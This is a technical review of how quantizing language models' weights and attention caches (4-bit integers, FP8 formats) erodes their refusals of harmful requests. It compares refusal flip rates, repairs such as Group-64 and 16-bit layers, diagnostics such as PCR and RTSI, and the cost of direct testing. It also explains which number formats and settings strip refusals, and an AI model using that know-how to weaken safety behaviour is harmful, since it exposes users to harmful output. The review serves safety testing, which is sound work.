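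A 4-bit cache changed Mistral's decision on 94 prompts without making the model measurably more permissive overall. Greedy decoding rules out random sampling as the cause. When the team repeated the test at a temperature of 0.6, the flip rate averaged 15.6% over three runs. Kadadekar's tests of the overall refusal rate would probably have found no significant effect here.

Qwen's losses at 4 bits are another matter. It lost 465 refusals and gained 2.

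Flip rates are mostly higher on HarmBench, where the models refuse less to begin with. Moving to HarmBench raises Llama's flip rate at 4 bits from 0.8% to 5.3% and DeepSeek's from 3.7% to 13.3%. Even at 8 bits, Qwen's rises from 0.2% to 3.5%. This fits the concern that blatant prompts hide small effects, although here too new refusals offset some of the lost ones. Llama's total refusal rate on HarmBench is 65.3% at 16 bits and 65.0% at 4 bits.

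Xu and colleagues also ran 12 adversarial conversations in which a harmless exchange leads up to a harmful request. At 4 bits, Qwen lost six of its eight original refusals and Mistral lost none of its six. Xu and colleagues describe this as amplifying the damage, but both models lost a smaller share of their refusals than they did on single prompts, and with so few conversations the comparison means little.

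### FP8 in vLLM

The test most relevant to FP8 is much smaller. Xu and colleagues served one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with vLLM 0.13.0 on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 and sent it 100 AdvBench prompts under each of three cache settings. They report the refusal rates and the losses, which together determine the gains.

| Cache | Refusals (of 100) | Lost | Gained | Conditional flip rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
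| FP16 | 99 | – | – | – |
| FP8, E4M3 | 93 | 7 | 1 | 7.1% (3.5% to 13.9%) |
| FP8, E5M2 | 69 | 30 | 0 | 30.3% (22.1% to 40.0%) |

The E5M2 result is very unlikely to be due to chance. All 30 changes were from refusal to non-refusal, whereas Mistral's changes went in both directions. The team didn't report a second 16-bit run to measure background noise, but noise is unlikely to overturn 30 refusals in a model that refuses 99% of these prompts.

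The evidence for E4M3 is weaker. An exact test on 7 losses and 1 gain gives p = 0.07, which on its own is just short of the usual significance threshold. The refusal rate fell by 6 points, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5. This clearly fails an equivalence test at 3 points, but it doesn't show that the true fall is larger than 3 points. E4M3 is the more relevant format because it is the one the Banterhearts certificate covers.

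The E4M3 result is more believable because Kadadekar's Report 145 found much the same on AdvBench, where Qwen2.5-1.5B lost six refusals and gained none. Xu and colleagues used a larger Qwen 2.5 model, a different GPU and another version of vLLM. One project presents its results as a null and the other as a collapse, but their E4M3 figures are close. Both suggest that Qwen 2.5 models lose a few percent of their refusals of blatantly harmful requests under E4M3, though neither sample is large enough to estimate the share precisely.

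Xu and colleagues compare FP8 with simulated 8-bit integers, which removed only 0.2% of Qwen's AdvBench refusals. They call E4M3 35 times worse and E5M2 roughly 150 times worse. But the 0.2% is a single lost refusal out of 515, and one more would halve both multiples. The comparison also uses 100 prompts in vLLM for FP8 and 520 in a simulation for the integers, so the software and the prompt sample changed along with the number format.

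The scale factors are not reported. If they were all left at 1.0, E4M3 would have capped the largest keys and values. But capping is unlikely to explain the larger loss with E5M2, which has a wider range. E5M2's coarser steps are a more likely cause.

In a second experiment, on an AMD MI300X, the team stored Qwen's cache in AMD's version of E4M3 with a separate calibrated scale factor for every channel, which is much finer than vLLM allows. At 16 bits, the model had refused all 19 direct harmful requests in the team's own set. It complied with three of them under FP8 and with one under 8-bit integers. Three out of 19 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 38%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But the result suggests that bad scale factors weren't the whole problem.

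Both FP8 experiments used FP8 only for the cache. The RTX 3090 doesn't support FP8 arithmetic, so vLLM presumably converted the stored numbers back to 16 bits before computing attention. The AMD test explicitly did the same. Neither experiment tested the FP8 attention that newer versions of vLLM use with FlashAttention 3.

The study provides strong evidence about integer caches of 4 bits and below but little about FP8. The AdvBench runs alone produced about 23,000 answers from integer caches across eleven models, while the vLLM test produced 200 answers from FP8 caches. All 200 came from one model, which was the most fragile of the eleven at 4 bits.

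Xu and colleagues estimate that E5M2 has an effective precision of only 3 to 4 bits. Taken literally, this predicts flip rates under E5M2 of about 15% for Mistral and 1% or 2% for Llama. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction, and the estimate is rough even for Qwen, which lost 30% of its refusals under E5M2 but 90% at 4 bits.

### Compliance or broken text

A judge has to label every answer as refusal or compliance, even if the answer is nonsense. If rounding breaks the model's ability to write, refusals will disappear, but harmful instructions won't necessarily replace them.

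A serious objection to the Qwen results at low widths is that the collapse isn't silent, whatever the model's answers contain, because the model is broken in general and ordinary tests would have caught it at once. Qwen's perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rises from 6.5 at 16 bits to 1,803 at 6 bits and almost 45,000 at 4 bits. (Xu and colleagues print the 6-bit figure as "1,803×", but 1,803 is the perplexity itself, about 277 times the 16-bit value.) The share of IFEval prompts on which Qwen followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits.

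Xu and colleagues can reply with the blinded audit of WildGuard, in which two people labelled 200 answers under instructions to count garbled ones as refusals. If most of Qwen's flips were garbled, the human flip rate should have been far below WildGuard's. They report flip rates of 90.5% by human labels and 90.3% by WildGuard.

That would nearly settle the matter if the human figure came directly from the audit, but it can't have for every model. The 200 answers cover four models, each with and without rounding, which leaves about 25 prompts per model. The paper reports human flip rates of 15.5% for Mistral and 1.0% for Llama, but 25 or so prompts can't produce a rate of 1.0%. The published rates must therefore combine the human labels with WildGuard's in a way it doesn't explain.

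WildGuard's handling of broken text is also inconsistent. In one experiment with Llama at 3 bits, it classified the answers to 16 prompts as compliant when only the keys were rounded, but as refusals when the values were rounded too. Those refusals averaged 76 characters, compared with 1,137 for the compliant answers, and Xu and colleagues concluded that WildGuard was counting garbled text as refusal. If it always did this, broken text would make the flip rates too low, and Qwen's real compliance would be even higher than reported.

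At 4 bits, WildGuard labels 97.2% of Qwen's answers to XSTest's safe prompts as refusals, but only 10.0% of its answers to AdvBench's harmful prompts. Xu and colleagues interpret such results as a loss of the ability to tell safe from unsafe, but a model that had only lost this ability would refuse both kinds of prompt at similar rates. WildGuard reads the prompt along with the answer, so when an answer makes no sense, the label may depend mostly on the prompt. In that case, Qwen's 90.3% shows that its refusals disappeared, but is little evidence that usable harmful answers replaced them.

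The objection is much weaker for Mistral, whose perplexity barely changes at 4 bits. Its flipped answers typically begin with the same few words as the 16-bit refusals, and the median first difference is at the sixth token, whereas all of Qwen's differ from the first token. Mistral is probably writing fluent text that drifts from refusal into compliance.

Qwen under FP8 lies somewhere in between, but the evidence is indirect because Xu and colleagues report neither perplexity nor sample answers for the vLLM runs. With simulated 8-bit integers, Qwen's perplexity was only 6% above normal, so it could still write. But it failed 23% of the IFEval prompts it had passed at 16 bits, and lost only one AdvBench refusal. The flip rates suggest that FP8 damages this model more than 8-bit integers do. If so, its ability to follow instructions has probably suffered at least as much under FP8, and the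 lost refusals would then be part of a broader decline that an instruction-following test could detect. Reading the 37 flipped answers from the vLLM test would show whether they contain real help with the harmful requests.

### Repairs and what they cost

Xu and colleagues tested two main repairs. One keeps the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits and rounds the rest. The other, Group-64, gives every group of 64 channels its own scale factor and zero point (the integer that represents zero), so outlier channels no longer set the step size for the whole vector. The table gives flip rates on AdvBench.

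| Model and cache | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Group-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 91.8% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

Each repair works very well on one model and poorly on another, so the team also developed a diagnostic for choosing a repair. The differences for Llama are only a few prompts and can be ignored.

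Protecting more layers doesn't always help. With only the first layer at 16 bits, Qwen's flip rate is 5.4%. It falls to 1.9% with two layers and 0.6% with three, then rises to 5.8% with four. Xu and colleagues suspect that the boundary between 16-bit and lower-precision layers causes additional damage. An operator would have to test each arrangement.

The repairs use more memory than the team states. It gives a 7% overhead for protecting two layers, which is the share of Qwen's layers involved (2 of 28). A 16-bit layer takes four times the space of a 4-bit one, so the cache grows by about 21%. For Group-64, the team gives an overhead of about 3%. If the scale factor and zero point take 16 bits each, they add 32 bits to every 64 values, which is 3% of a 16-bit cache but 12.5% of a 4-bit one. Either cache would still be far smaller than the 16-bit original.

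In a test on Qwen, neither repair slowed the server by more than 1% compared with a plain 4-bit cache. The server handled one request at a time, so the result may not hold when it handles many at once.

A system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests adds almost no overhead by comparison. It cut Mistral's flip rate at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%, though Qwen's fell only to 79.9%. The published rates for Mistral imply that the prompt also raised its 16-bit refusals from 328 to about 512, so it probably moved many borderline requests further from the point where rounding could change whether the model refuses. Many real services use some kind of system prompt, so the main results, which were obtained without one, may overstate how many refusals those services would lose.

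The team didn't test any of these repairs with an FP8 cache. Keeping two of Qwen's layers at 16 bits seems the more promising repair, and the 7% figure would be correct for an FP8 cache, because a 16-bit layer takes only twice the space of an FP8 one. Group-64 may help less, because it shrinks the equal steps of an integer format, whereas FP8 already uses smaller steps for smaller numbers. The AMD test gave every channel its own scale factor, which is finer than Group-64, but Qwen still lost three of its 19 refusals.

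## The case for testing every model and configuration directly

Qwen-2.5-7B refused less often with an FP8 cache, while the small Llama models showed no clear change. One response to such mixed results is that nobody should approve or ban a serving setting for all models. On this view, the only evidence that counts is a refusal test on the exact model, number format and software the operator will run.

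Both camps already accept part of the case for direct testing. Xu and colleagues found no bit width that was safe for all eleven of their models, and the Banterhearts certificate leaves operators of models above 4B to run their own tests. But the certificate exempts smaller models from retesting, which conflicts with the strict view that every model and configuration needs its own test.

### Good quality scores, lost refusals

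The main evidence comes from a study of compressed weights, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which compared 51 combinations of model and weight format. The six models were Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. The study tested GGUF, a format common for running models on local machines, at seven levels from 16 bits down to about 2. It also tested AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that store weights as 4-bit integers. It did not test FP8 weights or low-precision caches.

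Kadadekar measured quality mainly with BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Nine combinations counted as "hidden dangers", meaning their quality score fell by no more than 2 points while their refusal rate fell by at least 10.

| Model | Weight format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
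| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

An operator who looked only at BERTScore would have approved all nine. The refusal figures are all multiples of 1/220, so they presumably come from 220 harmful prompts. If so, Mistral's fall of 15.9 percentage points is a net loss of 35 refusals.

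The changes were much smaller at 8 bits. With Q8_0, GGUF's 8-bit integer format, refusal as labelled by the judge model changed by at most 2.6 points, but this result covers only four of the six models. The number of combinations implies that the other two had no 16-bit GGUF version and were compared against Q8_0 instead. Kadadekar doesn't name them, but they are most likely the two 7B models. If so, the study has no 8-bit result at 7B, and Mistral's losses are relative to an 8-bit version of the model.

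The smaller falls in the table are less certain because they seem to be based on a text rule's labels, not the judge's. By the judge's labels, no 3-bit GGUF model changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit row would fall below the 10-point cutoff. For Mistral-7B in one 4-bit GGUF format, the rule and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers from across the study. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9%, and Kadadekar reports that all nine cases still met the definition.

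Rounding may not have caused all of the losses. Seven of the nine cases are AWQ or GPTQ models, which ran in different software from the GGUF models. Each model had a single baseline, apparently a GGUF version, so these seven comparisons changed both the software and the number format. Two programs can, for example, format the same prompt differently before the model receives it.

Two results fit this explanation. Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ, although rounding seldom improves a model. GGUF's 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed judged refusal by at most 2.7 points, compared with up to 56.8 for AWQ. This isn't proof, because the methods round differently. A 16-bit refusal test in the AWQ and GPTQ software would settle the question, but the 51 combinations don't seem to include one.

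If a change of software can remove half of a model's refusals, an operator has good reason to test the final setup, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use these numbers as evidence about rounding.

For each model, Kadadekar also correlated every quality measure with every safety measure across the model's formats. All 36 pairings were positive for some models and negative for others. Chance alone would produce roughly this result. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would have the same sign for a given pairing only 2 times in 64, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would split. The result is consistent with quality scores being weak predictors of refusal, but it doesn't show that the relationship truly reverses between models.

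### The same method on two models

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* that a quantization method's effect on safety depends on the model. They applied three 4-bit weight methods to two models and measured the share of safe answers to 1,067 difficult prompts. Their judge model's ratings matched those of human raters 92% of the time.

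| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (93.1% at 16 bits) | Mistral-7B (84.8% at 16 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| QUIK | +0.2 points | −8.4 points |
| AWQ | −3.6 points | −1.7 points |
| QUIP# | −8.6 points | −5.3 points |

QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so an operator who used the Llama results to choose a method for Mistral would have picked the one with the largest safety loss.

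Both studies tested AWQ on Mistral-7B. It lowered the score by 1.7 points in this one and by 15.9 in Kadadekar's. The two results are compatible because one study counts safe answers and the other counts refusals, on different prompts and perhaps with different versions of Mistral. But they would lead an operator to opposite decisions about nominally the same compressed model.

### Screening by how refusals are worded

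Testing every configuration takes time, so Kadadekar looked for a quicker way to decide which ones need a full test. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) is a score based on the wording of refusals. Safety-trained models tend to open their refusals with the same few phrases. In this study, the models that lost many refusals also varied their openings more and wrote longer refusals.

The score combines changes in four features: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly the refusals spread over the openings, and their average length. Kadadekar scales each change to between 0 and 1, gives more weight to features that correlate with lost refusals, and adds up the weighted changes.

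With a cutoff of 0.10, the score marked 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. These included none of the nine hidden dangers, nor a tenth case that narrowly missed the definition. The result held when Kadadekar refitted the weights 45 times, leaving out one version each time. But the features and the cutoff came from the same data throughout, and catching all ten cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The best single feature, the share of unique openings, caught nine of the ten on its own.

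The screen also saves less work than it seems to, because it needs refusals from every configuration, so the tester still has to send the harmful prompts and collect the answers. The main work it can save is judging those answers. Kadadekar has calibrated the screen only on compressed weights and says that users should recalibrate it for models of 13B or more. An operator with a 70B model and an FP8 cache would therefore have to run direct tests to recalibrate the screen before it could replace any.

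### Looking inside the model

A test that needed no harmful answers at all would save more. Kadadekar's four internal probes, which failed to pick out the dangerous 4-bit models, each tried a different idea:

- **First-token uncertainty.** If rounding makes a model less sure how to begin its answer, it might slip from refusal into compliance. The change in uncertainty did not separate dangerous versions from the rest (p = 0.61).
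- **The refusal direction.** Rounding might rotate this direction in the activations. Its cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means no rotation, stayed above 0.97 in every 4-bit version.
- **Confidence.** Changes in how confident the model was had almost no correlation with the RTSI score (below 0.09 in size).
- **Safety-associated neurons.** Kadadekar took the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. They absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference very unlikely to be chance. But this happened in dangerous and harmless versions alike (p = 0.98).

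In the synthesis, Kadadekar concludes that the neuron damage is necessary for a loss of refusal but not sufficient. Under the margin model described earlier, this is because two models can suffer the same error, but only the one with the narrower margin will change its answer. A probe that measures only the error can't distinguish between them.

The negative result rests on a small sample. Only 11 of the 17 model versions were quantized, and Kadadekar's deployment rules rejected nine of those 11 after direct testing. The harmless group therefore had only two versions, apparently both of Qwen2.5-7B. Even a probe that ranked all nine rejected versions above both accepted ones would reach only p = 0.04, so a moderately useful probe could easily have failed to reach significance.

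The software problem could matter here too. The probes compared 16-bit and 4-bit models within a single family of software. If some refusals disappeared in the behavioural tests because of prompt formatting, there was no internal damage for the probes to detect. The probes are still not a practical tool, but it remains an open question whether better ones could work, particularly for an FP8 cache, which none of the four examined.

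### Per-Channel Reduction

Xu and colleagues are more optimistic about diagnosis. They designed Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) to predict which repair will restore refusals in a model with a low-precision cache. The procedure has four steps:

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time, keep all other layers at 16 bits, and send at least 50 harmful prompts. The layer that loses the most refusals is the critical layer.
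2. Count how many layers lose more than 10% or 20% of refusals on their own.
3. Return to the critical layer and round it in two ways, once with a single scale factor for the whole layer and once with a separate one for each channel. This step uses 20 prompts by default, or 50 if few refusals change.
4. Choose a repair from the results.

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scale factors) / (flip rate with one shared scale factor). In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer to 3 bits removed 33 of 48 refusals. Its PCR of 54.5% means separate scale factors would preserve 18 of those 33 refusals.

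A high PCR suggests that outlier channels are making the shared scale factor unsuitable for the channels that carry refusal. Xu and colleagues recommend Group-64 (one scale factor per 64 channels) when PCR is above 70%, and keeping the critical layers at 16 bits when it is below 30%. They recommend combining the two when PCR is between these values, or when it is high and many layers are affected.

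Every quantity in the PCR formula is a rate of lost refusals, so calculating PCR requires refusal tests, and more of them than a direct test does. Scanning Qwen's 28 layers with the team's 63 prompts produces 1,764 answers, whereas running all of AdvBench at both 16 bits and FP8 produces 1,040. The scan therefore can't replace a direct test, but it could help an operator choose a repair after a direct test has found a problem.

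The case that it helps is reasonable. On AdvBench, the prescribed repair reduced lost refusals in all nine of the team's main models. In OLMo-2-7B, whose family the team had not used to develop the method, the PCR was 100% and Group-64 restored 97.2% of the lost refusals. Across the eleven models for which Xu and colleagues tabulate both numbers, the rank correlation between PCR and the benefit of Group-64 works out at about 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

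But several of the team's own results fit poorly:

- **Llama-3.1-8B** has a PCR of 70%, and the team prescribes Group-64. On the team's own prompts, Group-64 made things worse, raising the lost refusals from 24 to 35 of 51.
- **Mistral-7B** has a PCR of 76.9% and the same prescription. On the same prompts, the model lost 23 of 38 refusals with or without the repair.
- **Mixtral-8x7B**, a model with 46.7B parameters, loses 67.3% of its refusals when only its critical layer is rounded, according to the main PCR table. The text and another table give 21.9%.

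Xu and colleagues' explanation for Llama's result, that the damage is spread over many layers, fits neither Llama nor Mixtral. Only three of Llama's 32 layers lose more than 10% of refusals on their own, and none loses more than 20%. In Mixtral, 19 layers lose more than 10%, but Group-64 still removed 78.8% of the losses.

Group-64 did better on AdvBench, where it roughly halved the number of refusals Mistral lost at 4 bits, but Llama lost too few refusals there to confirm the benefit.

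The Mixtral discrepancy looks like a clerical error. The model refused 32 of the team's 63 prompts at 16 bits. Seven out of 32 is 21.9%, but no whole number out of 32 gives 67.3%. Using 67.3% does reproduce the reported benefit of Group-64 exactly, so it is probably the loss from rounding all layers, entered in the wrong column. Even with that correction, seven lost refusals can't yield Mixtral's published PCR of 88.9%.

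The prescriptions aren't always consistent either. Yi-1.5-9B has a PCR of 50%, so under the published rule it should get 16-bit protection of the critical layer plus Group-64. The results table lists only Group-64, and the appendix recommends using more bits instead.

A separate experiment used KIVI, a published cache method that gives each key channel its own scale factor. If PCR measures what Xu and colleagues think it does, models with a high PCR should benefit most. With a 2-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B (PCR 87.5%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (PCR 54.5%) both regained 22% of their lost refusals. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between PCR and recovery is only about 0.14. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other model properties must play a part.

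The method is also harder to apply to FP8, because it works only if quantizing one layer by itself removes a fair number of refusals. Qwen lost 7 of 99 refusals when vLLM stored its entire cache in E4M3. Quantizing a single layer would probably remove fewer, and with 20 prompts the most likely count is zero, which makes the formula meaningless. The team had this problem with Mixtral and Yi-1.5-34B even under much coarser rounding, and had to increase the prompts to 50.

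### What a direct test costs

A single test is cheap, although expense is the usual objection to testing every configuration. Kadadekar's safety runs produced 48,603 answers, half of them to knowledge questions, in about 35 GPU-hours, or roughly 40 minutes for each combination of model and format. Judging took about another 20 minutes per combination. The 7B models ran on a rented GPU at $0.77 an hour, so an operator could test a small model for around a dollar.

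Larger models need more hardware. Xu and colleagues report 1.5 to 10 hours per model and ran their 72B model on eight GPUs. Even at the full 10 hours, that model would use 80 GPU-hours, and the 10-hour figure covers a sweep over several bit widths rather than a single comparison.

Testing literally every configuration requires many runs. Three batch sizes, prefix caching on or off, and three temperatures make 18 server configurations. Testing each at both cache precisions takes 36 runs, and a cautious operator would repeat them after every software update. More tests also mean more false alarms. If FP8 had no effect, 18 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still flag about one configuration on average.

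A live server doesn't have one fixed configuration, because the number of requests it handles together changes from moment to moment. Operators therefore have to decide which differences they can ignore, which is the kind of general judgement that testing every configuration is meant to avoid. The Banterhearts certificate is an attempt to make that judgement from data. The disagreement is about how far operators can generalise from a test result, and generalising across batch sizes seems much easier to defend than generalising across model families.

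### Why operators rely on accuracy benchmarks

A refusal test may cost little, but operators publish accuracy scores instead, partly because accuracy is easier to test. A short program can check the one right answer to a mathematics problem, while a refusal test needs harmful prompts and a judge whose labels someone has validated. Customers are also likely to notice wrong answers sooner than a missing refusal.

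Cloudflare compared 16-bit and FP8 (E4M3) caches for Kimi K2.6 on seven checks: five public tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, an internal benchmark, and the share of valid tool calls (requests that the model makes to outside software). It described the results as "indistinguishable". The largest difference was on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, where the score fell from 80.29% to 79.29%.

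None of the seven checks measures refusal. The word "safer" in the post's title refers to preventing one customer's request from reading another's cached data. Cloudflare may have run refusal tests without publishing them.

Such checks have some value for safety. They would catch a model that rounding had broken outright, and an instruction-following test can reveal a problem while the model retains nearly all its refusals, as happened with Qwen-2.5-7B in 8-bit integers. A bad score is therefore a good reason to reject a configuration, and is much stronger evidence than a good score.

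Cloudflare's setup also differs from those in the published refusal studies. It runs the two phases of a request, prefill and decode, on separate machines, and keeps the cache at 16 bits during prefill and in FP8 during decode. Kimi K2.6 also has far more than 70B parameters. Kadadekar's null results and the losses in Qwen are therefore weak evidence about that combination. The FP8 cache raised Cloudflare's peak output by about 41% and cut the cost per token by roughly 30%. Running a few hundred harmful prompts at each precision would cost very little compared with those savings.

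## How much rounding error FP8 adds and where it falls

Two 8-bit caches of the same size can affect a model's refusals differently. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B kept almost all its AdvBench refusals with simulated 8-bit integers but lost 7.1% with E4M3 and 30.3% with E5M2. Integers space their values evenly, while floating-point formats crowd them towards zero. Which format does less harm therefore depends on whether the model's refusals rely on large or small cached values.

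### The worst case for a single number

*P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention* (2026) gives the formula for E4M3's ordinary positive values as 2^(E−7) × (1 + M/8), where E is the stored exponent and M is an integer from 0 to 7. From 2ᵏ up to but not including 2ᵏ⁺¹, the format has eight values spaced 2ᵏ/8 apart. Rounding to the nearest value changes a number by at most half that spacing, or 2ᵏ/16. The number is at least 2ᵏ, so the error is at most 1/16 of it, or 6.25%.

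E5M2 has only four values in the same interval, which doubles the maximum rounding error to 12.5%. BF16, the format E4M3 usually replaces, has a maximum of about 0.4%, one-sixteenth of E4M3's. If numbers fall evenly between the available values, the typical (root-mean-square) error in E4M3 is between 1.8% and 3.6%, compared with its maximum of 6.25%.

These percentages hold only inside the format's normal range, which for E4M3 runs from 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) to 448. Below 2⁻⁶, the gap between representable values stays fixed at about 0.002, so the percentage error grows as numbers shrink, and the smallest ones round to zero.

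### One large channel among small ones

Suppose the numbers in a key vector run from 0 to 100 because of one outlier channel, and the scale factor for FP8 is 1.0. An 8-bit integer format divides that range into steps of 100/255, or about 0.39, so rounding changes each number by at most 0.2. The FP8 format E4M3 has steps of 8 between 64 and 128, but only 0.125 just above 1.

| Format | Largest error near 90 | Largest error near 1 |
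|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 0.2 (0.2%) | 0.2 (20%) |
| E4M3 | 4 (4.4%) | 0.0625 (6.25%) |
| E5M2 | 8 (8.9%) | 0.125 (12.5%) |

FP8 stores the small channels more accurately than 8-bit integers do, but the outlier much less accurately. For numbers near 90, E4M3 is about as coarse as a 4-bit integer and E5M2 about as coarse as a 3-bit one. Xu and colleagues estimate that E5M2 has an effective precision of 3 to 4 bits, which is reasonable for outlier channels. For numbers near 1, however, both FP8 formats are finer than 8-bit integers.

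An average over all channels hides this difference. If one channel is near 90 and the other 127 are just above 1, the expected total squared error is about 1.6 with integers and 5.5 with E4M3. Almost all of the integer error is in the small channels, while 97% of the E4M3 error is in the outlier. On an AMD GPU, Xu and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.0294 for Qwen's FP8 cache and 0.0158 for 8-bit integers. The FP8 error was nearly twice as large, but the mean doesn't show which channels had the extra error.

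Qwen lost the fewest refusals with integers, more with E4M3 and the most with E5M2. Rounding errors for values near 90 rise in the same order. If the model's refusals depended mainly on small channels, integers should have done the most damage. The results therefore suggest that FP8's damage in this model comes from outlier channels, but only tentatively, because the integer and FP8 tests weren't directly comparable.

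### From a rounded key to a different answer

To compute an attention score, the model multiplies each query channel by the matching key channel, adds the products, and divides by the square root of the channel count, about 11.3 for 128 channels. Suppose the query has a value of 3 in the outlier channel and the key has a value of 90, which E4M3 rounds to 88. The score falls by 2 × 3 / 11.3, or 0.53.

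The softmax then raises e to the power of each score, so the token's weight relative to the others is multiplied by e^−0.53, or 0.59. A token that had half of the attention now has 37%. With the same query value, the largest possible rounding error in a channel whose value is near 1 would lower the token's share only from 50% to 49.6%.

An attention score is a single sum over channels, so a large error in one outlier channel can outweigh accurate values from all the others. Refusal can therefore suffer even if it has no special connection to that channel. If the error lowers the score of the word that makes a request harmful, the model may give that word too little weight.

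Rounding errors that all tokens share cancel out, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If every key has 90 in the outlier channel, FP8 rounds them all to 88 and the attention weights don't change. But rounding can distort small differences between tokens. Keys of 91 and 93 become 88 and 96, so a gap of 2 grows to 8, while keys of 89 and 91 both become 88 and the gap disappears. The damage therefore depends on the outlier's size, how the channel varies from token to token, and how strongly the query uses it.

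When the server also computes attention in FP8, it also rounds the queries and the attention weights. *ZYFA* (2026), a study of such routines on AMD hardware, explains that the weights at this stage are at most 1, so many fall in the coarse lower part of E4M3's range. Without further scaling, any weight below 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth, becomes zero. Multiplying the weights by 256 before rounding lowers this cutoff by the same factor, and *P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention* analyses why that value works well. Xu and colleagues' FP8 results apparently don't include these errors.

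### Keys cause most of the damage in some models

Values enter attention after the softmax, so no exponential amplifies their rounding errors. The model also averages the values, which partly cancels independent errors. This suggests that keys should be more sensitive to rounding than values. Xu and colleagues tested this by rounding only the keys, only the values, or both to 4-bit integers. The table shows how many AdvBench refusals each model lost.

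| Model (refusals at 16 bits) | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (515) | 475 | 3 | 465 |
| Mistral-7B (328) | 38 | 29 | 50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (376) | 41 | 29 | 47 |
| Yi-1.5-9B (478) | 23 | 9 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-7B (488) | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (504) | 11 | 17 | 24 |

The other three models lost at most four refusals in any condition. Xu and colleagues conclude that keys account for 76% to 102% of the damage in eight of the nine models. The counts support this for only seven, because Mistral-Small-24B lost no refusals when both keys and values were rounded, so no percentage can be calculated for it. The percentages also exaggerate the dominance of keys. In Mistral-7B, rounding only the keys reproduces 76% of the loss from rounding both, but rounding only the values reproduces 58%. Keys clearly dominate in Qwen, and probably in DeepSeek and Yi.

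Keys also tend to contain larger numbers. In these tests, their mean squared error was 4 to 87 times that of the values, depending on the model, and about 35 times in Qwen. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the softmax from that of the keys' larger error.

Accuracy tests provide some independent evidence. Kurtić, Goin and Marques, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, tested a cache method that can use different bit widths for keys and values. On a retrieval task, Qwen3-30B scored 42.3% with both at 4 bits. Reducing only the keys to 3 bits lowered the score to 33.5%, and also reducing the values lowered it only slightly more, to 31.2%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 48.6% with 3-bit keys and 50.3% with both at 3 bits, so the pattern is less clear for that model.

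None of these experiments rounded only the keys to FP8. The larger numbers in the keys would still produce larger absolute errors, so keys are probably more sensitive than values under FP8 too. Keeping the keys at 16 bits and storing only the values in FP8 would halve the memory savings. That might be worthwhile for a model like Qwen, but the FP8 settings that vLLM and SGLang document apply one format to the whole cache.

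### Refusal directions and outliers

Xu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why some models lose refusals so easily, based on the few activation directions that refusal seems to depend on. Researchers find a refusal direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts.

According to the paper, safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the representation as a whole. The estimate comes from α, the average squared activation along the refusal directions divided by the average along all directions. If noise is equally strong in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio for refusal is α times the overall ratio, so an α of 0.01 would make refusal 100 times more vulnerable.

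Xu and colleagues don't report measuring α. They chose values of 0.001 to 0.01 because these would explain why refusals can collapse while perplexity barely moves. The factor of 100 to 1,000 is therefore a hypothesis, although they present it as a finding in the abstract. The assumption of equal noise in every direction is also a poor fit for FP8, which puts most of its error in the largest channels.

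The second part of the explanation concerns the channels that carry refusal. They may be separate from the outlier channels, in which case a shared scale factor sized for the outliers leaves them with too few steps. Or they may coincide with the outliers. Xu and colleagues express the difference in their channel-geometry bound:

PCR(MSE) = 1 − (average of R_c² over the safety channels) / R²

Here R_c is the range of channel c, and R is the largest range of any channel in the layer. PCR(MSE) is the share of the squared error in the safety channels that disappears when each channel gets its own scale factor. It is the theoretical counterpart of the PCR diagnostic, which counts lost refusals instead of measuring error.

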